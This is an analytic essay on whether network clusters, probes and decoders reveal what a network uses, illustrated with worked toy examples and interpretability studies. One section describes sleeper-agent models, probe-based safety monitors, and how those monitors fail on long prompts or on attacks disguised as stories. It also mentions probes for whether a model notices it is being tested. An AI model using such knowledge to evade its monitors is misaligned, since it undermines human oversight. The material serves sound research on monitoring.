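Other critics questioned whether a belief needs a separate part of the network. Egan finds a gap between the first two steps of the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They start from the premise that no identifiable substructure represents a given proposition, and conclude that the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. This follows only if whatever plays a causal role must be an identifiable substructure, and they give no argument for that.

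Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. The gene is realised by a complicated chemical structure that probably has no special importance in the laws of biochemistry, but geneticists can still correctly say that the gene causes the disease. Similarly, a belief could be a cause even if the combination of weights and activations that realises it looks arbitrary to someone describing the network unit by unit.

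Clark (1989), in *Beyond Eliminativism*, goes further and holds that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically quite different, and that the grouping is legitimate if it helps to explain. Words like "belief" could do this even if they did not pick out any discrete state of processing. Green (1994) describes Clark's analogy with a struck match in a review of his book *Associative Engines*. "The match lit because it was struck" leaves out the chemistry of combustion, but it is a good explanation because the match would not have lit if nobody had struck it.

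Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?* that Clark turned this into a test for which beliefs are causes. A belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose I see a car crash and dial 999. I would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but I would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. The test picks out the right belief without requiring us to find either one in the brain.

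Stich objects that the test fails when a backup cause exists. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test then implies that the belief about the train was not a cause, even though it was.

The four-weight network has a version of this problem. Suppose its output unit switches on when the total exceeds 0.5, and we present P and Q together by adding their codes, which gives (2, 2, 0, 0). The total is 2, so the unit switches on. If we delete either P or Q from the weights, the total is 1 and the unit still switches on. By Clark's test neither fact is a cause, although each contributes 1 to the total. Here we can settle the matter by looking at the contributions, so a failed test need not mean that there is no answer to find. But Stich's example requires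 a system that can use one fact while holding the other in reserve, and in this network both facts contribute whenever both codes are present.

In *Associative Engines*, Clark defended the existence of beliefs without requiring them to cause behaviour in a simple way. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes him as rejecting the idea that everyday psychology must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". Clark largely follows Daniel Dennett, for whom a believer is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally. A familiar objection is that a robot working from an enormous look-up table would then have beliefs. To exclude the robot, Clark also requires a believer to be conscious and able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept. Stich doubts that his cat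 could recognise such mistakes, though most people think cats have beliefs.

This defence can't be transferred to clusters, whatever its merits for beliefs. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark treats a belief as a fact about the skills of a whole creature, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect regions of a single network's activation space to encode the contents of ordinary beliefs. A cluster is by definition a fact about one layer, and a look-up table could produce the same answers as Network A without having a hidden layer to cluster. If we defend a cluster only on the grounds that it helps us predict the network, we have retreated to the claim that the cluster is correlated with the behaviour.

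Egan's analogy is more useful here because in it genes are still real causes inside the organism. By this analogy, clusters are not ruled out as causes just because the weights contain no separate part for each one. But geneticists accept that a gene causes a disease because changing the gene changes the disease, and we would need the same kind of evidence for a cluster.

### Same clusters, different learning

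Paul Churchland's argument about learning grants that clusters, or the regions they mark out, may be enough to explain what a network does at present. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), which McCauley (1993) quotes at length in *Brainwork*, Churchland wrote that knowing how a network partitions its activation space may be enough for "accurate short-term prediction". But he held that we need the weights to predict or explain how the partition will change with experience.

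A network with two weights is enough to make the argument precise. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that by w₂ to get the output, so y = w₂w₁x. Networks with weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 2) and (0.5, 4) both compute y = 2x, so they give the same output for every input.

Clustering can't distinguish the two networks either, except by scale. In the (1, 2) network, the inputs 1, 1.2, 3 and 3.2 produce hidden activations equal to the inputs. In the other network, they produce 0.5, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.6. The two cluster trees have the same shape, but every join is half as high in the second. Measuring distance after the readout weight removes even this difference, because 2 times the distances in the first network equals 4 times the distances in the second.

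Now train both networks on one example, in which the input is 1 and the target is 3. The error is ½(3 − y)², and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.1. To reduce the error, each weight changes by the learning rate times the shortfall times the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The slope for w₁ is w₂, and the slope for w₂ is w₁:

w₁ increases by 0.1 · (3 − y) · w₂

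w₂ increases by 0.1 · (3 − y) · w₁

Both networks start at y = 2, which is 1 below the target of 3. The weights (1, 2) become (1.2, 2.1), and the output rises to 2.52. The weights (0.5, 4) become (0.9, 4.05), and the output rises to about 3.65, well past the target. The two networks continue to differ over the next steps.

| Training steps | Output of the (1, 2) network | Output of the (0.5, 4) network |
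|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.52 | 3.65 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 3.29 |

One network approaches the target steadily while the other swings back and forth around it. After one step, the hidden activation for an input of 1 has grown by 20% in the (1, 2) network and by 80% in the other. Churchland's claim is correct for this pair, since the same partition changes differently in the two networks even though both are trained on the same example.

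With one hidden unit, an analyst who kept the scale of the activations could recover the weights. If the hidden activation is 0.5 and the output is 2, the outgoing weight must be 4. This method fails when the hidden layer has a second unit. Suppose both hidden units have an incoming weight of 1, so that each copies the input. The outgoing weights are 1 and 1 in a "balanced" version of the network, and 2 and 0 in a "one-sided" version. The two versions have identical hidden vectors and outputs for every input, but after one step of the same training, the output for an input of 1 is 2.42 in the balanced version and 2.62 in the one-sided version.

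An analyst could tell the two versions apart by setting the hidden layer to a vector that no input produces. With the hidden units at 1 and 0, the balanced version outputs 1 and the one-sided version outputs 2. Replacing one recorded vector with another would not distinguish them, because both versions produce the same output for every recorded vector. The difference in learning is therefore detectable in what the hidden layer would cause, but not from the clusters or from swaps between them.

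### Present behaviour and future change

Churchland did not think the weights explain everything. In another passage that McCauley quotes from the same book, Churchland wrote that people react to the world in similar ways "because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned", not because their brains match synapse by synapse. He called the partitions the closest thing in the brain to a person's conceptual framework.

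McCauley notices a tension between the two passages. Churchland treats the weights as a deeper level than the partitions when he discusses conceptual change, but he uses the partitions to explain why people behave alike. McCauley concludes that explanations of behaviour usually work best at the level of partitions, and that partitions matter more to a good account of how concepts change than the passage about learning suggests.

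The obvious way to reconcile the passages is to read one as explaining what a network does now and the other as explaining how it will change under training. These two effects need not have the same cause, and the same description need not suit both.

The two-weight network supports this reply. Replacing the weights (1, 2) with (0.5, 4) makes no difference to the present output, which depends on the weights only through their product. The same replacement makes a large difference to the output after a training step. On the target of 3, with both networks at y = 2, that output is

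2 + 0.1 · (w₁² + w₂²) + 0.02.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights (1, 2) and (0.5, 4) produce the same output because both pairs have a product of 2, but their sums of squares are 5 and 16.25. If a training step adds 0.1 times each weight to the other, the products become 2.52 and 3.645. The product is therefore enough to explain the network's current output, but explaining how that output changes in training also requires the sum of squares.

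The formula also shows that explaining learning does not require the full list of weights. The networks with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same product and sum of squares, and their outputs stay equal through every later step because the update rule treats the two weights alike. The sum of squares is a coarse description that groups networks by how they learn, even when their hidden activations differ, as they do here, where those of the (2, 1) network are twice as large.

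Conceptual change depends on the weights, the data and the learning rule together, although Churchland wrote that the weights were sufficient by themselves. If the target had been 2, neither network would have changed. The learning rule matters too. We can divide each network's step by its own sum of squares and use a learning rate of 0.5, so that the (1, 2) network moves exactly as before. The outputs after one step are then 2.52 and 2.50, and the large difference has almost vanished.

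Clark defends beliefs with a similar reply. Churchland had objected that everyday psychology explains so little about learning. Clark answers in *Dealing in Futures* that it was quite plausibly never meant to, so this is hardly a failure. Someone who describes a network by its clusters can say the same, provided they offer the description only as an account of the trained network. The reply is harder for Shea to use, because Shea's case for clusters relies on a premise about training that the clusters cannot explain.

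A partition based on familiar inputs doesn't fully account for how a network behaves now, let alone how it will learn. According to McCauley, Churchland held that systems with virtually identical partitions would react differently to new inputs, as well as learn differently from them. A reaction to a new input is present behaviour. Suppose each hidden unit in the balanced and one-sided versions has its own input number, and the two numbers were always equal during training. On such inputs, the two versions have the same hidden vectors and the same outputs. On the new input (1, 0), before any further training, the balanced version outputs 1 and the one-sided version outputs 2.

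The division is also clearer for language models than for brains. A brain changes as it acts, so the "short term" in which its partitions stay fixed may be brief. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so researchers can study its present behaviour without asking how it would learn. If a developer trains it further, Churchland's point applies, and two models that passed all the same tests may respond differently to the same new data.

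### Reading structure from training

Clark had compared cluster analysis to a competence theory, but he was cautious about it by the time of *Associative Engines*. In Green's summary of the method Clark describes there, researchers train a network on a task without assuming any principles in advance, then use cluster analysis and similar statistics to find the principles that describe its performance. According to Green, Clark warns against treating these statistics as the real explanation, mainly because they leave out important facts about how such systems change over time.

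In Elman's later experiments, which Stich describes in his review of the book, some networks could not learn a task when simple and complex examples were mixed from the start, but succeeded when the simple examples came first. Others succeeded when their memory for earlier words was limited at first and grew during training. To explain why one network learned the task and another did not, we have to know the order of events in training. A cluster tree of the finished network is a poor guide to that order, though the order can somewhat affect the geometry of a layer.

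Clark took these results to mean that connectionism and developmental psychology could be usefully combined. Stich was doubtful, and distinguished two ways of interpreting a trained network. On a modest interpretation, the finished network resembles a human ability, and training is just a convenient way of setting its weights. On a developmentally realistic interpretation, the training also resembles the way children learn. Stich thought the realistic interpretation was hard to defend because, as Clark conceded, backpropagation is implausible as an account of minds or brains.

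Stich's objection matters if a network is supposed to model a person, but not if we want to understand the network itself. NETtalk learned to pronounce English by backpropagation, and methods based on backpropagation train today's language models, though it may be a bad theory of how children learn English.

Green raises a different difficulty for the contrast between clusters and learning. As he understands them, some of Geoffrey Hinton's networks, which learn without being given correct answers, carry out something like cluster analysis themselves to form their representations. In a simple network of this kind, each unit has a position, and the unit nearest to an input moves a little towards it. Suppose two units start at 0 and 10, and the nearer one moves a tenth of the way to the input. An input of 4 would move the lower unit to 0.4, whereas an input of 6 would move the upper unit to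 9.6, because the boundary between them is at 5. In networks like this, the partition is one of the causes of future change, the role that Churchland reserved for the weights.

Interpretability researchers have recently begun to use the way language models learn as evidence about their structure. In developmental interpretability, they compare copies of a model saved at intervals during training and look for points at which a new ability and a new internal structure appear together. In a related approach, they estimate how strongly each component of a trained model would respond to small changes in the data, such as the addition of more computer code. They then group components by their patterns of response rather than by the similarity of their activations.

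The two-weight networks have the same outputs and, apart from scale, the same clusters, but their response to new data distinguishes them and shows which weight in each changes more. When the target rises from 2 to 3, w₁ moves twice as far as w₂ in the (1, 2) network and eight times as far as w₂ in the (0.5, 4) network.

But a component can respond to new data without contributing to what the network does now. In the one-sided version, the second hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the output. One training step raises that weight to 0.1, and the outgoing weight of the first unit, which produces the whole output, rises by the same amount. Grouping units by how their outgoing weights respond would therefore put these two together. Before the training step, however, switching off the first unit reduces the output for an input of 1 from 2 to 0, while switching off the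 second leaves it at 2.

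## What probes and decoders can read, and what the network uses

An analyst names the branches of a cluster tree after it is built, but chooses what a probe should detect before training it. The analyst might choose nouns, false statements or requests for help with a cyberattack, then label a set of inputs accordingly and train the probe to recover the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what a network represents.

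### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a noun, the formula is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight per unit, w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. The result, p, is the probability the probe gives to "noun". With more than two labels, each label has its own weights and constant, which give it a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

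Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The network's weights stay frozen. The analyst then tests the probe on inputs left out of training. Two common measures of performance are accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

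For the vectors dog (0.9, 0.1), cat (0.8, 0.2), run (0.1, 0.9) and eat (0.2, 0.7), a probe with w = (4, −4) and b = 0 gives "noun" probabilities of 0.96, 0.92, 0.04 and 0.12, so it classifies all four words correctly. It gives the same probabilities whether the network's readout weights are +1 and −1 or +1 and +1, because a probe, like a cluster tree, contains no information about those weights.

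A probe's high accuracy can mislead if later layers don't use the information it reads, if the probe has learned the task itself and relies little on what the network computed, or if it reads another property that correlates with the label.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

If a network's vectors identified each word but contained nothing about grammar, a probe with enough weights could still memorise that "dog" is a noun and "run" is a verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word.

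They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one could have got most of its score by memorising. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to identify.

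*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. A word's random label depends only on which word it is, which the vectors do encode, so the control score measures the network as well as the probe. Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have produced its result by memorising.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurs. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC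 of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The probes must therefore read something besides position, but we can't tell what it is from their selectivity.

### Probes that read a correlated property

A probe can learn to detect an incidental feature of its training data, just as the network in the tank story learned to detect morning light. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell which of three kinds of reasoning a language model was doing. The probes were 100% accurate, but their accuracy fell to chance after the researchers subtracted the effects of the questions' source, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

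The title overstates what the subtraction can show. Each kind of reasoning came from a single set of questions, so subtracting the source also subtracts the kind of reasoning. This overlap is reason enough to distrust the original 100% result, but it doesn't prove that the model represents only format. Sahoo and colleagues also pushed the activations along the directions they had found, which affected reasoning no more clearly than pushing along random directions did.

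A better design breaks the link between two correlated properties before the probe is trained. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When a new probe was trained on examples in which format did not predict purpose, the error fell to 7.2%, and the probe still identified every test written in a casual style. The activations had therefore contained a better cue than format, but the first probe's training did not favour it, because format worked just as well on the training data.

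### Removing what a probe reads

To find out whether later layers use a property, we can remove it from the activations and see what changes. With a linear probe, this means subtracting the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

For our four words, this moves dog, cat and run to (0.5, 0.5) and eat to (0.45, 0.45). The readout with weights +1 and −1 now produces 0 for every word, so its output unit no longer switches on for the nouns. The readout with weights +1 and +1 still produces 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Removal therefore shows a difference between the two networks that the cluster tree and the probe could not show.

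In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method and applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Removing one direction is seldom enough, because other directions may carry the same property. They therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did little better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

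| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

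Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt the network's performance, although six are too few to estimate a correlation well. Removing grammatical relations did the most damage, even though they were the hardest for probes to read. Removing phrase boundaries, which probes could read well, did no harm.

These results come from runs in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal had a smaller effect. A property can thus be irrelevant to one task and slightly useful for another, even at the same layer of the same network.

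A flaw in the method is that removing a property thoroughly can also destroy other information that the network uses. In the four-word example, a new probe can still pick out "eat" after the first subtraction because it lies slightly apart. All the vectors now lie on one line, so a second subtraction moves every word to (0, 0). This changes the output of the +1 and +1 network, even though that network never separated nouns from verbs.

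Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found this problem when they repeated three of the BERT experiments. For grammatical relations and the 45 tags, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label: the line from the average vector for that label to the average for all the others. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, this took 45 directions instead of 765. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. A second method, LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it to 71.0%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but removing them lowers accuracy by about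 23 to 29 points, rather than the 82 in the original study.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary experiments. Removing too much can make an unused property look important, but it is a poor explanation for a removal that does no harm. Barez and colleagues note that a harmless removal can still mislead, because the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute the answer. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a trade-off between removing a property completely and leaving other information intact in all the leading methods it tested. It also found that changing a property to a different value was more reliable than deleting it.

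In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a truth probe's direction matter to a language model instructed to give false answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

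Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's score much more than the shared features did, so the probe relied heavily on features that had little effect on the model's answers.

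The size of the gap is less certain because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which would give those features some advantage. When they selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

A network can also use states that probes read poorly. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing middle-layer states changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a state has no effect. The paper also found the reverse in the final layer, where a probe could read the count from states but replacing them did not change the answer.

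Where a property sits in the activations can matter as much as whether it is there. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) splits the activations of speech models into the part that the model's output step reads and the part it does not read. The influence of emotion information on the models' answers depended on both the part and the layer. Replacing this information in the unread part had little effect. In the one model and dataset examined layer by layer, its influence peaked in the middle of the network and faded towards the output.

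### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have had this argument about brain scans. In a typical experiment, a person looks at stripes tilted one way or the other while a scanner measures blood-oxygen signals in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers then use a method called decoding, in which they train a linear classifier to predict the tilt from the voxel readings, just as a probe is trained on activation vectors.

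Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They use "representation" to mean a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, whereas decoding shows only that the state carries the information.

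The case for the dictum depends on an analogy between the classifier and a neuron. A neuron can combine the signals it receives from a brain region in a weighted sum, much as a linear classifier does. If the classifier can extract the tilt in one step, the neuron should be able to as well, so the information must be in a form the brain can use. Researchers avoid nonlinear classifiers for the same reason, since these might extract information that no neuron could.

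Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. The first visual area of the cortex, V1, represents tilt in columns of cells that are too narrow for ordinary voxels to separate. A classifier that decodes tilt may instead be using uneven sampling of the columns, biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped patch. So even when decoding is right about what a region represents, it may be right for the wrong reason.

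Decoding can also mislead researchers about what a brain region represents. Most cells in the motion area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half the cells in V1. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. In macaques, researchers failed to decode face identity from scans of certain regions, although single-neuron recordings showed that those regions strongly represent it. A classifier can also succeed by using a different code from the brain's. In a simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, a classifier recovered numbers stored in binary by using features of their decimal form, because each system maps onto the other.

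The best defence of decoding links it to behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging shapes, and could decode the shape's category from two parts of the visual system. The category was decodable from the lateral occipital cortex only when people answered correctly, but from the other region whether or not they did. This suggests that people's answers depended on the lateral occipital cortex and not the other region, even though both contained the information. Carlson and Ritchie also found that people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary, as we would expect if cases that were easier for the classifier were also easier for the brain.

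Ritchie and colleagues accept that such results are better evidence, especially when a psychological model predicts the link in advance, but do not consider them sufficient. A region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. In the shape experiment, for example, paying closer attention could sharpen the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex and improve the answer, even if the answer depended on another region.

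The dictum fails for artificial networks, although part of the case for it is stronger for them. We can record every unit exactly, and each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum. If a linear probe can read a property, a unit in the next layer could read it too, given the right weights, but the network may not have those weights.

### What a monitor needs

A probe can give good warning of a behaviour even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads, just as a barometer can warn of a storm without causing it. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", language models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular year. MacDiarmid and colleagues asked such a model whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted its average activation vector for "no" from its average for "yes". The resulting direction identified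 triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

This doesn't show that the direction causes the dangerous behaviour, but an alarm only needs a signal that stays reliably correlated with the behaviour on the inputs it will receive. Explaining or editing the behaviour requires a state that the network uses.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones in seven language models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on malicious requests from two other datasets. The researchers then made malicious requests harmless without changing their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of them as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased these requests, the probes classified most of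 them correctly, so the wording had caused the errors. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did about as well as the probes on the original datasets.

More varied training data and a better prompt can improve probes. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Adding a short instruction to classify the request, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction, raised the probes' average AUROC by up to about 0.04. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved the probes' ranking of requests about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself.

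Long prompts can also make a probe fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A basic linear probe that averaged its scores across all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts, which were mostly harmless computer code.

Averaging can produce such a failure even if the probe gives the attack's tokens the same scores in short and long prompts. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score +3 each, all other tokens score −0.5, and the alarm sounds when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2, and the alarm sounds. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −0.5, and it doesn't. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the attack in both prompts, but it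 would also give a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off the alarm. One probe that used the highest score caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The researchers settled on a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini. Attackers who adapt can still evade the chosen probe, which missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story.

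Some probes still work without retraining when the prompts change. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses probes to detect when a language model mixes up which items in its prompt go together. The researchers trained a probe once for each of six models, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering information. After each change, the probe was still better than the model's own confidence at detecting errors in all six models. With two changes at once, it was still better in five.

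In the same study, the researchers used the probe to edit the activations as well as monitor them. When the probe's reading disagreed with the model's answer, they pushed the activations towards the reading, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried. The models had therefore made some of their original mistakes even though a probe could read the right answer from their activations, and their later layers could use that answer once the researchers had strengthened it.

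## Testing clusters and directions by intervening on them

Researchers usually use activation patching to test whether a cluster or direction is a cause of a network's behaviour. They copy an internal state from one run of the network into another.

### Running a patching test

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe patching with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To test whether some internal state carries the landmark's location, a researcher can follow these steps:

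1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and record the state.
2. Write down the prediction, which is that this state will make the model answer "Paris" to the other prompt.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt (the base), put the recorded state in place of the model's own, and let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, then repeat with other pairs of prompts and with control states that should have no effect.

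Without the second step, any change in the output could pass for a success.

The state can be a layer's whole activation vector, the centre of a cluster, or the vector's position along one direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched vector is

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

where h_b is the base run's vector and h_s is the source run's. The formula replaces the amount of v in the base vector with the amount in the source vector and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

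We can try this on the example of dog, cat, run and eat, using the readout that switches on when the first number minus the second exceeds 0. The base word is "dog", whose vector (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| What replaces part or all of dog's vector | New vector | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector for eat | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.5 | off |
| Centre of the verb cluster | (0.15, 0.8) | −0.65 | off |
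| Eat's position along (1, −1)/√2 | (0.25, 0.75) | −0.5 | off |
| Eat's position along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.85, 0.05) | 0.8 | on |
| Whole vector for cat | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | on |

The last row matters because replacements between clusters can show that later layers respond to a difference between the clusters, but not that differences within each cluster don't affect them.

### Removing, swapping and adding

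A researcher can also remove a state or add something to it. Suppose an output unit switches on if either of two hidden units is on. When both are on, removing one doesn't change the output, so neither is necessary. When both are off, switching on either one switches on the output, so each is sufficient. If the output unit instead needs both hidden units, removing either one switches it off, but switching on just one has no effect.

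Removing a state tests whether it is necessary, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. A swap does both, because it replaces the base run's value with another. If the answer changes as predicted, the new value was sufficient for that change, given the rest of the base run. If a swap or a removal has no effect, the network may just have a second copy of the state.

Removing an activation also requires choosing a value to replace it. If we set the hidden vector in the four-word example to (0, 0), the total is 0 and the output unit stays off for every word. If we instead set it to the average of the four vectors, (0.5, 0.475), the total is 0.025 and the unit switches on for every word.

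Tests that remove information from activations, as amnesic probing does, need a control removal of the same size. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports such a test on transformers that process sequences of brackets. A probe could decode distances from a subspace (a set of directions) of the activations. Removing 2, 4 or 8 dimensions of that subspace had almost no effect on behaviour. Removing the same number of random dimensions lowered accuracy substantially, so the first result was not due to the model being insensitive to removals of this size.

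Adding a direction usually means steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of the difference between two classes' average activations, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their easy and hard features. Steering can give useful control over a model, but a large enough multiple may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

### Weekdays on a circle

In one well-known case, clustering led researchers to a structure that interventions then confirmed. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) took sparse autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B and clustered their dictionary directions by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activation vectors using only that cluster's directions and plotted the result.

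In GPT-2, separate clusters arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. In Mistral, days and months also formed circles. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by how hard it was to split each shape into simpler independent parts. The clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

They then looked for a task in which a model might use the circles, and chose prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They also tested Llama 3 8B, where they found similar circles without clustering.

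| Model | Correct on weekdays, of 49 | Correct on months, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, which no one could tell from its plots alone.

For the main intervention, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that maps activations to points on a circle, with the seven days at equal angles. They took a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is" and replaced the vector at "Monday". The new vector had another day's position on the circle, such as Thursday's, and was otherwise the average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should then move towards Saturday. They made 294 such swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how far the model's scores moved from the original answer towards the predicted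 one.

In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, swapping the position on the circle had almost as much effect as swapping the whole vector. It usually worked better than copying only the five directions of greatest variation. As a further control, the researchers replaced the whole vector with the average. The effect of the swaps faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

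Engels and colleagues set everything off the circle to an average, so each day had one replacement vector at a given layer, whatever the prompt. Seven vectors produced nearly the full effect in the weekday task, so differences among the vectors the model naturally produces for "Thursday" contribute little to this arithmetic. This is unusually direct evidence for a coarse description. It shows that the circle is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. They averaged out the rest of the vector because the model might also hold the day somewhere else.

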